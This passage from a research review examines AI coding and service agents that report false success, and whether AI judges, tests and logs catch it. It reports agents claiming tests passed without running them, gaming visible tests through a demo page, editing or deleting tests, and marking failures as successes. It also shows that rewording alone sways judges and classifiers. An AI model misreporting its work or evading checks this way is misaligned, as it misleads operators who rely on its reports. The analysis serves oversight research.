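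A summary can leave out most of an agent's actions without overstating what was done. The median session had 59 actions and the median summary made four claims, and a summary that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. Thin summaries still matter when choosing which configurations to keep, because they give the operator little to check. The amount left out is almost useless as a warning sign, since summaries omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where a developer later had to change the agent's code.

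In the 2,327 sessions with a stated plan, the more an agent departed from its plan, the more its summary resembled the plan instead of the log (a rank correlation of 0.55). This suggests that when the work does not go as planned, a summary is more likely to describe what the agent intended to do than what it did. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured only the order of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running commands, so the result does not establish that the summaries were wrong about outcomes.

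Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims lacked support, but the measure failed validation. A language model judged whether the log supported each claim, and a person who could not see its verdicts then judged 99 of the same claims. The model accepted 67% and the person only 36%, with agreement barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They therefore draw no conclusion from the model's overall figure of 35.3% of claims unsupported. That figure is close to the 37.2% from Yang and colleagues only by coincidence, because theirs is a share of reports.

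The hand-checked claims include examples of unsupported reporting. In one summary, an agent said that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, an agent reported a new pull request, but the log contained no command that would create one.

### Why estimates run from 2% to 80%

The measurements answer different questions:

| Study and figure | What it counts | Out of | Does it estimate r? |
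|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues: 80.4% | Reviews that deny or leave out a gap | Incomplete reviews | Yes, if the task is to open every file |
| Advani, AppWorld: 75.8% | Failures recorded as successes | Failures with a recorded status | Yes, but only for runs that record a status |
| Advani, tau2-bench: 35.6% | Failures with a message claiming success | All failures | Yes, for an operator who reads that message |
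| Yang and colleagues: 37.2% | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | All sampled reports | No |
| Zhang: 1.8% | Sessions with severe overselling | SWE-chat sessions judged | No |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich: 9.4% | Actions that the summary mentions | All logged actions | No |

The rate of false success depends heavily on the denominator. Advani's 616 false successes are 35.6% of the failures on tau2-bench, 7.0% of the runs that looked successful and 6.2% of all runs. An operator who wants to know how likely a report of success is to be false needs the 7.0%. Using the 35.6% instead would overstate that chance fivefold. The 6.2% is the gap between the reported and verified success rates.

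The two rates of false reporting in SWE-chat differ mostly because the studies set different thresholds for severity. Yang and colleagues counted any claim that went beyond the evidence, including a wrong total, while Zhang and colleagues counted only flagrant or consequential cases. Yang's rate is about 20 times Zhang's. Neither threshold matches what an operator needs to know, since Yang's includes many reports on work that is good enough to keep, and Zhang's excludes some failures that pass as successes but are neither flagrant nor destructive.

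How often agents overstate their work also depends on the type of task. OverclaimBench consists entirely of long file reviews, where a complete review is tedious to do but easy to claim. In phone support, a false claim of success is easier to catch because the customer will notice that the phone still doesn't work. Most coding work probably falls somewhere between, since some errors surface the first time the program runs and others stay hidden for months.

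The way cases were selected biases some estimates upward and others downward. AppWorld's rate excludes agents that stopped without reporting anything. SWE-chat may underrepresent failures, because developers who abandon a session's output may never save its log. The classification by Yang and colleagues omits unnoticed errors, which are the ones that would help a configuration get selected.

None of the three SWE-chat studies yields r, because none independently established which tasks had failed. Zhang's 1.8% is closer in form to the gap because it is a share of all sessions, but it leaves out milder cases and may include sessions where the main task succeeded. The best direct estimates of r for reasonably recent models are therefore Advani's, at roughly 45–47% for airline and retail service and 3% for telecom. The OverclaimBench rates are useful for long reviews of the same type but should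 not be applied to other work.

### Whether newer models report more honestly

AI developers publish some measurements of their own in system cards, the capability and safety documents released with a model. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviors seen in coding work.

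Digital Applied (2026), an agency's review of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, puts the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6% for Fable 5, down from 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. These percentages estimate r only if every test case contained a failure that the summary should have disclosed. Part of the improvement may also be because Fable 5 is a top model and Sonnet 4.6 is a smaller one.

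Fable 5 did much worse on OverclaimBench, where it denied or did not mention the gap in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews. The two results can both be right, because an agent may describe a coding session accurately and still fail to mention files it never opened. A low rate on one test is therefore little guarantee of a low rate on another.

OpenAI's models have also misreported their work. According to Smyth and colleagues, after the o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for honestly admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the card gives "barely any details" about an internal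 test for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and omits even the number of test items.

Honesty also hasn't improved steadily from one release to the next. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models" because it more often complies with instructions to assert something it knows to be false. This finding is more about obedience to an operator than about how an agent reports its own work, although an instruction file could be one source of such pressure.

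Evidence from real use suggests the opposite of what Anthropic's summary test found. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.6% of the misalignment episodes Tang and colleagues identified in developer sessions recorded between September 2024 and April 2026, and its share grew over that period. The share could have grown even if inaccurate self-reporting became less frequent, provided other kinds of misalignment declined faster. The growth may also reflect developers delegating longer tasks and relying more on agents' final reports.

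Rates of overstatement have fallen on at least one developer's own test, but the independent studies do not show a general decline. Those studies also lag behind the models in use. Smyth and colleagues tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since succeeded. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports that testers found the new models communicate more clearly than earlier ones. Clearer reports help an operator only if they are accurate, since clarity may make a false report more persuasive.

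## Whether tests, logs and AI judges catch the overstatement

An operator who distrusts an agent's report can check it against test results, a log or a second model's opinion. This lowers the false-success rate r only if the check rejects failed work. A check that catches most failures may still catch few of those that the agent reports as finished, because the agent has usually already fixed or admitted the problems it noticed.

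### AI judges

Advani tested whether AI judges could tell false successes on tau2-bench from real ones. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. For each of 295 runs, a judge gave a confidence level and a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task. Advani tried five versions of the prompt. One contained the whole transcript, one left out the closing message, one added a checklist, one removed everything the agent had written to the customer, and one told the judge to go through the transcript turn by turn. Three of the judges also received the benchmark's task specification, including the list of expected actions.

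Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best score was 0.640, from Sonnet 4.5 reading the transcript without the closing message. With the whole transcript, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.576 and GPT-4o 0.488. Adding the task specification didn't help much. Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.632 with it.

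The agent's wording explains some of the judges' errors. Every judge tended to rate a failure as more complete when the agent had claimed success than when it had admitted failing. Advani also had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of admitted failures to claim success confidently, leaving the agent's actions unchanged. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 such runs. The judges were also poor at working out from the actions whether the task was done, scoring only 0.48 to 0.61 when they saw none of the agent's messages.

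In AppWorld, where agents write no closing message, Advani concluded that judges took long sequences of actions as a sign of completion. The best AUROC there was 0.537, but the test compared false successes with admitted failures. Every run had therefore failed, and even a perfect judge of completion would score about 0.5. Scores far below 0.5, such as 0.274 for Sonnet 4.5 with a checklist, are more informative because they mean that the judge tended to rate false successes as more complete than admitted failures.

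A much simpler method did better than the AI judges on tau2-bench. Advani trained a classifier on the words and word pairs in runs with known outcomes. If an operator sends the most suspicious 10% of runs to a human reviewer, the classifier catches 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half the runs the classifier flags are false alarms.

These two percentages come from tests with different shares of false successes. The published precision figures imply that the share was about 7% of runs in the classifier's test and nearly half in the judge's. When nearly half of the runs are false successes, flagging a tenth of the runs can catch at most about a fifth of the false successes. If the share were 7% in the judge's test too, the judge would catch about 16% of the false successes, still far less than the classifier.

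The classifier's 72% is probably too high for new tasks. That figure is consistent with an AUROC of about 0.94, which the classifier reached when runs of the same task could appear in both training and testing. When training and testing shared no tasks, its AUROC was 0.83, which corresponds to catching about 45% of false successes if the scores are roughly normally distributed. Versions trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored below 0.70, although a simpler version recovered to about 0.79 with 50 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain.

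The classifier also depends on wording, and "has been" and "successfully" were among its most informative phrases. It works while agents keep phrasing their messages the same way. If operators dropped the configurations it flagged, the remaining ones might include some that make the same false claims in other words. When Advani reworded messages, the classifier's output changed in 10 of 50 cases, and Advani considers the classifier about as vulnerable to rewording as the judges.

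AI judges have done well elsewhere. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, each in a folder with test cases that the agent could read and edit, so an agent could cheat by copying the expected answers into its program. The judges saw the problem and the finished program, but not the agent's account of it. On problems with a clear specification, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case of cheating, and GPT-4.1 made no known errors.

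The judges were tested on only 12 cases of cheating, and the published rates imply that about four of these were on clearly specified problems. People mostly reviewed submissions that some automated method had already flagged, so the count would usually miss cheating that none of the methods flagged.

The two findings are compatible because the judges had different jobs. A judge can see the line of code that makes a program read its answers from the test file. When an agent never issues a refund, no line in the transcript records the omission, and the judge has to notice that an action is missing or has the wrong details. The EvilGenie judges also had to decide whether a program was an honest attempt rather than whether it worked. On the clearly specified problems, between 21% and 37% of each agent's submissions were honest attempts that were wrong. A judge is correct to call such a program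 legitimate, but an operator who takes the verdict as a sign of success will be misled. Gabor and colleagues add that short contest programs are probably easier to judge than large code bases.

Recent judges may also be better than the ones Advani tested. The GPT-6 Astra detector from Yang and colleagues, which compares reports with the record of the work, found most of the unfaithful claims. When the same model was simply asked to find such claims, it could still read and search the record but scored about 13 points lower on macro-F1, a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Instructions on what to compare therefore helped considerably, whereas Advani's checklist did not. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the reason for this difference is unclear.

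The detector also can't find errors that don't show up in the agent's records. For example, if the agent's commands all appear to work but the change never reaches the customer, comparing its report with the commands won't reveal the failure. Yang and colleagues took their correct labels from the same records, so the detector's score doesn't account for such errors.

### Tests

A test checks an agent's work by running it, so confident wording can't influence the result. The failures a test misses depend on who wrote the test and which behavior it covers.

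Tests that an agent writes for itself add little evidence that its reported success is real. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software over several stages, when a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, the work passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. Some of the stages that failed the hidden tests may have been hard, so *FeatureArc* also compared attempts at the same stage of the same task. In that comparison, the work passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the agent's own tests had passed and 47.9% when they had failed. An agent that misunderstands a request is likely to write a test with the same misunderstanding.

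Regression tests check that existing features still work, so an agent can pass all of them while making almost no progress on the request. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tested 15 agents on finding and repairing bugs in interactive software. The agents preserved existing behavior in 97.5% to 100% of tasks, but the best agent completed only 59% of the tasks, mostly because agents did not fix the bug. The gap was even wider in *Take It From Here* (2026), where agents took over existing projects. Most of their work built successfully and passed the regression tests, but only 9% passed the tests for the requested change.

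Tests that people write for the requested change are a stronger check. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined how much these tests miss. METR asked four open-source maintainers, who decide which changes enter their projects, to review 296 code changes written by AI agents without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. Most of the changes had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues.

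Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted 68% of these. After METR adjusted for that baseline, the share of the agents' changes that passed the tests was still about 24 percentage points higher than the share the maintainers accepted, and the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed.

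Across the five models, about 56% of attempts passed the tests, and about 32% were acceptable after the adjustment. If acceptance is the standard for done, the false-success rate r is the share of unacceptable attempts that passed the tests, which is 0.24/0.68, or about 35%.

That figure depends heavily on the standard for success. Maintainers rejected some changes for failing to fix the issue or breaking other code, and others for poor style. An operator who only needs working code would count the changes rejected for style as successes. The agents also had one attempt each, without the feedback a human contributor would get, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

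Tests can also fail good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the tests in a pull request often check one particular solution and may be too strict for others. This raises m, the share of real successes that look like failures. In a small check, METR found only one issue out of 27 where the maintainers would have accepted a change that failed the tests, which suggests that the problem is minor on SWE-bench Verified.

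The agents in METR's study could not see the tests that graded them. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied what changes when an agent can run the tests while it works. They asked GitHub's Copilot agent, using either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library (code that other programs can call). A set of 222 tests compared the new table's behavior with the original's. A library displays nothing by itself, so the tests ran against a demonstration page that was supposed to use it.

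There were 18 runs, six in each of three conditions. In the first condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them and see which ones passed, but it was told they were an aid and not the goal. In the third, it could also run the tests, but its instructions left out that warning and some other guidance. The agent could never read the tests' code.

Without access, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. With access, 11 of 12 runs passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those 11, the agent had built some or all of the tested behavior directly into the demonstration page, and the matching part of the library was either missing or unused. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the library. In one run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. In another run, where the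 page did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed with that code disabled.

Suppose a run counts as done only if it passes at least 221 tests and the page uses the library for all four of the functions that Ma and colleagues examined. An operator who looks only at the test score would then see the following:

| | Runs | Done (p) | Looks done (s) | Failures that look done (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cannot run the tests | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 6 |
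| Agent can run the tests | 12 | 4 | 11 | 7 of 8 |

Access to the tests led agents to finish more libraries, but it also made nearly every remaining failure look like a success. The agents did not correct this impression in their final messages. One described a full set of table components, but it had delivered a single 1,758-line application file with no library.

This evidence comes from a few runs of one task, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behavior is. *AgentSWE* (2026) found a similar pattern when coding agents had to build other agents. The coding agents fitted their work to the example cases they could see, and the best of them averaged only 19.1 points when building an agent from scratch and 31.6 when editing an existing one.

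Visible tests also have benefits. In an experiment from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), two models scored 4 to 5 points higher on later requests when they could see the tests for earlier ones. The tests protected existing behavior and showed the names and conventions that later work had to follow. Hiding every test would therefore reduce verified success somewhat.

A partial test score can also make an agent's work look more complete than it is. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) placed agents in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues and gave them 101 development assignments. The agents had to gather the requirements from colleagues and documents, and private tests checked their work. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for new behavior but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. If test results were independent, an operator who tried three of these tests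 at random on a typical run by these models would see all three pass about a quarter of the time (0.63 cubed).

Missing information was only part of the problem. According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German news report on the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra passed nearly 79% of the tests when it received every requirement in advance, but it completed only eight assignments. According to the same report, Claude Opus 5.5 marked 826 requirements as done in its handover notes, and 255 of these (31%) failed their tests. The 31% is a share of the claims, not of the failures, so it does not estimate r.

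Not all long tasks have low completion rates. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulated 56 nine-hour working days at different companies and used programs to check business outcomes, deadlines and prohibited actions. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days without breaking a rule, but 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%.

### Agent-written logs and independent records

An operator who says "I checked the logs" may mean the agent's own notes, such as progress files, status fields, to-do lists and handover messages. The operator may also mean records from the system where the work takes place, such as a payment provider's list of processed refunds or a code-hosting server's record of changes that reached a branch. An agent can write "refund issued" in its notes whether or not it issued the refund, but it can add an entry to the provider's list only by making the refund happen, unless it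 has another way to edit the list.

The AppWorld status field looks like a system record, but the agent chooses its value, so where a log is stored doesn't show whether it is a system record or the agent's own report. Advani excluded two scaffolds because agents using them never recorded a failure; they recorded "success" 2,602 times. An operator who relied on those entries would count every failed run with a recorded status as a success, so r is 100% among those runs.

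The agent can't alter what the scaffold's transcript of commands and responses records, but it decides which commands to run. If it prints "all tests passed" without running any tests, the transcript accurately records that text. If it weakens a test and then runs it, the transcript contains a real pass. An operator who searches the transcript for signs of success will find them in both cases. Someone who reads the whole transcript could notice the problem, as could an AI judge that compares each claim with the commands behind it.

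Agents sometimes change the tests. Cornelißen reports that in SWE-CoWork, agents altered or deleted test code in 15 of 94 assignments that explicitly prohibited changes to existing tests. Gabor and colleagues found that Google's Gemini CLI edited the test script once and deleted it five times. The solution was correct in the case where it edited the script, and it deleted the script only after the tests had passed, so none of these changes produced a false success. An operator can detect such changes by comparing the test files with a saved copy, or keep them from affecting the result by running a fresh copy of the tests that the agent can't access.

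A useful record has to be outside the agent's control and also cover what the user requested. The 222 tests in the data-table experiment gave accurate results that the agent could not forge, but they tested the demonstration page and not the library. A database query has the same weakness if the operator checks that a reservation exists but not that it has the right date.

### Effects on the false-success rate

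How a check changes r depends on which failures it catches and whether some configurations benefit more than others from the failures it misses.

| Check | Failures that still pass | Likely effect on r |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-written log or status field | Whatever the agent reports as done | None |
| Tests the agent wrote | Errors that the tests share with the work | Small reduction |
| Regression tests | New work that is missing or wrong | Small reduction where agents rarely break old features |
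| AI judge that reads the transcript | Plausible work with a confident report | Uneven reduction that depends on wording |
| AI judge that compares claims with the record | Failures that the record does not show | Reduction for all configurations, if the record is good |
| Hidden tests of the request | Requirements without a test | Reduction for all configurations |
| The same tests, when the agent can run them | Work fitted to the tests | Fewer failures, but most of the remaining ones may pass |
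| Independent record of the outcome | Effects outside the record | Reduction for all configurations |

A judge that reduces overstatement more for one configuration than for another can bias the choice of which to keep. Suppose two configurations each complete 60 of 100 tasks and falsely report success on 20 of their 40 failures. An operator who believes the reports credits each with 80 successes and has no reason to prefer one. The operator then adds a judge that rejects every reported failure and accepts every real success. The judge also accepts 40% of the false claims from the first configuration, which writes plainly, and 70% of those from the second, which writes confidently. The first now appears to complete 68 tasks and the second 74.

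The judge has lowered r from 50% to 20% for the first configuration and to 35% for the second. Both estimates are now closer to the truth, but the operator has gained a reason to prefer the configuration that writes more confidently. The pass rates in this example are invented, and Advani's rewriting test supports only the general mechanism, that a change in wording alone can change a verdict.

A judge can also help when one configuration admits most of its failures and another admits few. An operator who believes their reports will overrate the second more than the first, and a judge that rejects some of the false claims reduces that gap. Whether adding a judge helps or harms the choice therefore depends on whether the configurations differ more in how often they claim success or in how persuasively they do so.

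The wording of an agent's report doesn't affect its test results, but tests can still favor a configuration by missing failures that it produces more often. When the agents in the data-table experiment could run the tests, the one using GPT-5.5 left part of the library missing or unused in five of six runs, compared with two of six for the one using Claude Opus 4.7. Both Claude cases were under the looser instructions. All seven of these runs scored 221 or 222, as did the four in which the library worked, so an operator comparing scores had no reason to keep the configuration that had built what the user asked for.

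## How large the gap must be before selection favors misrepresentation

An operator who compares two configurations by apparent success keeps the less capable one when its gap exceeds the other's by more than the difference between their verified success rates. Neither gap's size alone determines the choice. In a larger population, selecting by apparent success raises the average false-success rate unless the configurations that overstate most are also sufficiently worse at the work. Both thresholds are this reference's own derivations from s = p + (1 − p)r. They show what follows from particular values of p and r and do not describe any operator's actual decisions.

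### Two configurations

Suppose configuration A completes more of its tasks than configuration B. Each one's apparent success rate is its verified rate plus its gap, so B looks better than A when

B's gap − A's gap > A's verified rate − B's verified rate.

Suppose configuration A completes 60% of its tasks and misreports 20% of its failures as successes. The gap between its apparent and verified success rates is 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08, so its apparent rate is 0.68. Configuration B completes 50% of its tasks and misreports a fraction r of its failures, so its apparent rate is 0.50 + 0.50r. This exceeds A's apparent rate when r is above 0.36. At r = 0.36, B's gap is 0.18, which is 10 percentage points larger than A's and cancels A's 10-point lead in verified success.

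The same threshold is easier to apply in terms of visible failures. A failure is visible if it doesn't pass as a success, so the share of tasks that visibly fail is (1 − p)(1 − r). An operator who relies on reported success keeps the configuration with the fewest visible failures. A has 32 per 100 tasks (0.40 × 0.80). B fails 50 tasks to A's 40, so it matches A if 64% of its failures are visible, compared with 80% of A's.

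When A reports cautiously, B needs a lower r to overtake it. If A also fails to report 5% of its real successes, its apparent rate drops to 0.65, and B overtakes it at an r of 0.30.

If both configurations have the same r, the difference between their apparent success rates is (1 − r) times the difference between their verified rates, so the lead shrinks but the ranking stays correct. With r at 0.50 for both, A appears to complete 80% of its tasks and B 75%. The gaps between their apparent and verified rates are 20 and 25 points, yet the operator still keeps A. When the verified rates are closer, a much smaller gap can reverse the ranking. A configuration that completes 90% of its tasks and reports a fifth of its failures as successes has a gap of only 2 points, but it looks better than one that completes 91% and reports every failure.

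The false-success rates (r) that Advani measured in customer-service runs ranged from 0.13 for GPT-5.2 to 0.79 for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. With rates that far apart, apparent success is almost useless for judging ability. A configuration with an r of 0.13 that completes 78% of its tasks visibly fails on 19% of them (0.22 × 0.87). A configuration with an r of 0.79 that completes 9% also visibly fails on 19% (0.91 × 0.21), so both appear to succeed 81% of the time. If the first configuration completed less than 76% of its tasks, it would look worse than a configuration with an r of 0.79 that completed none.

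This comparison is only arithmetic and does not describe those two models. It assumes that the operator reads only closing messages, recognizes every real success, and notices every failure that the message does not clearly present as a success. It also assumes that r does not change with the success rate. That is doubtful, because a configuration that fails 91% of its tasks fails different kinds of tasks from one that fails 22%.

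### Hard tasks and high false-success rates

Raising a configuration's verified success rate, p, by one point raises its apparent success by 1 − r points, while raising its false-success rate, r, by one point raises apparent success by 1 − p points. A one-point increase in r therefore raises apparent success about as much as an increase of (1 − p)/(1 − r) points in p. This ratio rises as tasks get harder, because an agent that fails more often has more failures it can report as successes.

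In the table below, B's completion rate is always 10 points lower than A's, and A's r is always 0.20. The last column gives the value of B's r at which B looks as good as A.

| A's verified success | B's verified success | B's break-even r |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 0.73 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.60 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.36 |
| 30% | 20% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0% | 0.28 |

On easy tasks, B must report most of its failures as successes to make up the difference, but on the hardest tasks it needs an r only slightly higher than A's.

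In Advani's results, the exchange rate varied between types of task. In the telecom part of tau2-bench, agents completed about 89% of tasks and r was 3%, so one point of r was worth about 0.1 points of verified success. In the retail part, they completed about 78% and r was 47%, so one point of r was worth about 0.4 points. The effect of difficulty can be partly offset by a lower r, which lets more of any real improvement show. Within AppWorld, r was lower on harder tasks.

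As r approaches 1, selection for competence disappears. If r were exactly 1 for every configuration, all of them would look perfect, and an operator who relied on reported success would have no reason to prefer a capable one. In AppWorld's Spotify tasks, Advani found that agents recorded success for 94.5% of the failures that had a status. At that rate, a configuration whose true completion rate was 10 percentage points higher would appear only about half a point better. For Amazon tasks, r was 65.2%, and the same improvement would appear as about 3.5 points. Advani suggests that the Spotify tasks involve mostly reading, so an agent can plausibly claim to have finished without changing anything, whereas an Amazon order leaves a record if it goes through.

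### A population of configurations

Operators often choose among many configurations and repeat the choice, so the long-run result depends on averages over all the configurations in use. The Price equation describes how selection changes such averages. Harris (2026) derives it in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* before extending evolutionary theory to AI systems that design their own successors. The equation splits the change in any trait's average into selection, which raises the average if carriers with more of the trait leave more copies, and transmission, which changes it if copies differ from their originals.

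If operators keep and copy configurations in proportion to apparent success, the equation for the false-success rate is

Δr̄ = Cov(s, r)/s̄ + T.

A bar marks an average over the population, and Δ marks the change over one round of retention. Cov(s, r) is the covariance of s and r, which is positive when configurations with a high r tend to look more successful. T is the average change in r from original to copy. The calculations below set T to zero, so copies overstate as much as their originals.

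Suppose half the configurations in use are like A, with a p of 0.60 and an r of 0.20, and half are like B, with a p of 0.50 and an r of 0.50. A appears to succeed 68% of the time and B 75%. The covariance of r and s is 0.00525 and the average s is 0.715, so one round raises the average r from 0.350 to 0.357. After ten such rounds, B makes up 73% of the population, average r is 0.42, and average verified success has fallen from 55% to 53%.

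An approximation that works well when configurations do not differ too widely separates the effect of ability from the effect of overstatement:

Cov(s, r) ≈ (1 − r̄)Cov(p, r) + (1 − p̄)Var(r).

Var(r) is the variance of r, which measures how much configurations differ in it. The covariance is positive, so average r rises, when

Cov(p, r)/Var(r) > −(1 − p̄)/(1 − r̄).

The left side is a slope, the average change in verified success for each one-point rise in r. If average p is 0.8 and average r is 0.4, the right side is −0.2/0.6, or about −0.33. Average r then falls only if verified success falls by more than 3.3 points, on average, for each 10-point rise in r. If ability and overstatement are unrelated, the slope is zero and average r rises. With only two equally common configurations, the condition is the same as the pairwise threshold.

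The rule that retention is proportional to s is a simplification, since many operators keep only the configuration that looks best. To the same approximation, a steeper rule changes how fast r rises or falls, but not whether it rises or falls.

By the same method, average p falls only if Cov(p, r)/Var(p) is below −(1 − r̄)/(1 − p̄). With the averages above, each one-point rise in verified success would have to come with a fall in r of more than 3 points. Between the two thresholds, selection gives operators configurations that complete more tasks but report a larger share of their failures as successes.

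The OverclaimBench results from Smyth and colleagues give a rough estimate for real agents. Averaged over the 12 models, agents opened every file in 30.5% of reviews, and r was 80%. Models that misled more were somewhat less thorough, and the share of complete reviews fell 4.7 points for each 10-point rise in r. That fall would have to exceed 34 points to keep selection from raising average r. If operators retained these 12 models in proportion to how often their reviews looked complete, one round would raise average r by about 0.8 points and leave the average share of complete reviews almost unchanged. Twelve models on one type of task are not a typical population of configurations, but where r is already this high, an operator can learn very little from reports about which agents did the work.

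### When deception and capability both earn rewards

Harris reaches a stronger conclusion about the long run. In Harris's model, AI systems design their successors, and a system's fitness is the amount of computing power people decide to give its descendants. Harris proves that if fitness is the sum of a reward for capability and a reward for deceiving human evaluators, the population average of each reward converges to its highest reachable value.

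The proof makes four further assumptions:

- Capability and deception are independent, so any level of one can occur with any level of the other.
- Successors inherit them separately. A deceptive system is neither more nor less likely than an honest one to design a capable successor.
- Every system has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only further copies of itself.
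- Fitness has an upper limit.

Locked copies preserve whatever fitness a system has achieved, and Harris proves that average fitness then converges to the highest reachable total. Without a condition like this, fitness could decline to zero. Because capability and deception are independent, the highest total combines the highest reward for each. The average total can therefore converge to its maximum only if the average rewards for capability and deception both converge to theirs.

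Locking is plausible for an instruction file or skill, which an operator can copy unchanged for as long as it seems to work. It is less plausible for a configuration that depends on a hosted model, which the vendor may replace. Independence is also questionable, because misleading reports and incomplete work are slightly linked on OverclaimBench.

In Harris's model, a given amount of deception adds the same fitness however capable the system is. But in the formula for apparent success, overstatement adds (1 − p)r, which shrinks as a configuration improves. Raising r from 0.20 to 0.50 adds 15 points to apparent success if the configuration completes half its tasks, but only 0.6 points if it completes 98%. At p = 1, overstatement adds nothing because there are no failures to report as successes.

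This difference weakens Harris's conclusion but does not overturn it. Even if perfect work and perfect concealment are both impossible, apparent success is highest when p and r are both at their maxima, so Harris's other assumptions would still push both up. The pressure on r would be weak for configurations that rarely fail, and a difference of 0.6 points would be too small to detect in a few hundred tasks. However, if operators gave better agents harder work, p would fall and the reward for overstatement would rise again.

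Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria instead of human judgment, which would remove selection for deceiving human evaluators but not for exploiting the criteria. The value of r depends on whether failed work can pass. Automated tests are objective, but in the data-table experiment by Ma and colleagues, seven of the eight failed runs passed nearly all the tests when the agent could run them.

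The model also leaves out how people respond to what they observe, so nobody discovers a deception and acts on it. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a different model to show how much a rare event can matter when it affects every copy of an agent at once. All copies face the same situation, and only those that choose the rewarded action leave copies of their own. If the environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20%, a single copy does best by always finishing the task. But if every copy does so, the whole line dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. Long-run growth is highest when 80% of copies finish the task and 20% follow the rule.

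The model is about actions rather than reports, and complete elimination is an extreme penalty. It is relevant to retention because a configuration that appears more successful on average may still not last if one exposed failure leads operators to drop every copy of it.

### Decisions from a few tasks

The thresholds so far assume that the operator knows each configuration's apparent success rate exactly. An operator who has watched an agent attempt 20 tasks has only an estimate. Suppose A has an apparent rate of 0.68 and B, with an r of 0.50, has an apparent rate of 0.75. If each attempts 20 tasks and a coin toss settles ties, B looks better about 69% of the time. With 200 tasks each, B looks better about 94% of the time. The additional tasks make the estimates of apparent success more precise but don't correct the false reports, so the operator becomes more likely to make the wrong choice.

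With only 20 tasks per configuration, an operator who verified every outcome would still prefer B about 26% of the time by chance, although A's long-run completion rate is 10 percentage points higher. With 200 verified tasks each, the error rate would drop to about 2%. But if the operator relies on reported success and B overstates its results enough to look better than A, more data makes the operator more likely to choose B.

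Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, measured how often small samples misrank candidate scaffolds during an automated search for better ones. They replayed 24 completed searches in which the program had scored every candidate on 300 tasks, as if it had scored most candidates on only 60. For pairs of candidates whose full scores differed by at most 3 points, the smaller samples gave the right order 63–73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

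Scoring all candidates on the same, most informative tasks gave the best results. An unusually hard set of tasks then lowers every candidate's score, so it distorts the comparison less. But this practice also makes a difference in r easier to detect, and without independent verification the operator will mistake that difference for one in ability.

Luo and colleagues also recommend scoring candidates quickly during the search and scoring the leading ones more thoroughly at the end. When they left out the final stage, the average score of the chosen scaffolds on new tasks fell by 1.7 points. Their tasks had reference answers or explicit rules, so the final stage corrected for chance. A final stage that relied on agents' reports would again give high scores for overstatement as well as ability.

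### Disappointment without misrepresentation

A configuration can do worse after selection than it did before even if every report about it was accurate. Suppose ten configurations all complete 60% of their tasks in the long run, and the operator correctly checks 20 tasks for each. The configuration with the highest score will have completed about 76% of its checked tasks on average, because the operator picked the luckiest one, but it will complete 60% of new tasks.

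This effect is known as the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, credit Smith and Winkler's 2006 work in decision analysis, among other sources, and apply the idea to systems that propose changes to themselves and keep those that score better. For the best-looking of several candidates, they show that the expected overestimate is

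(1 − h)σκ.

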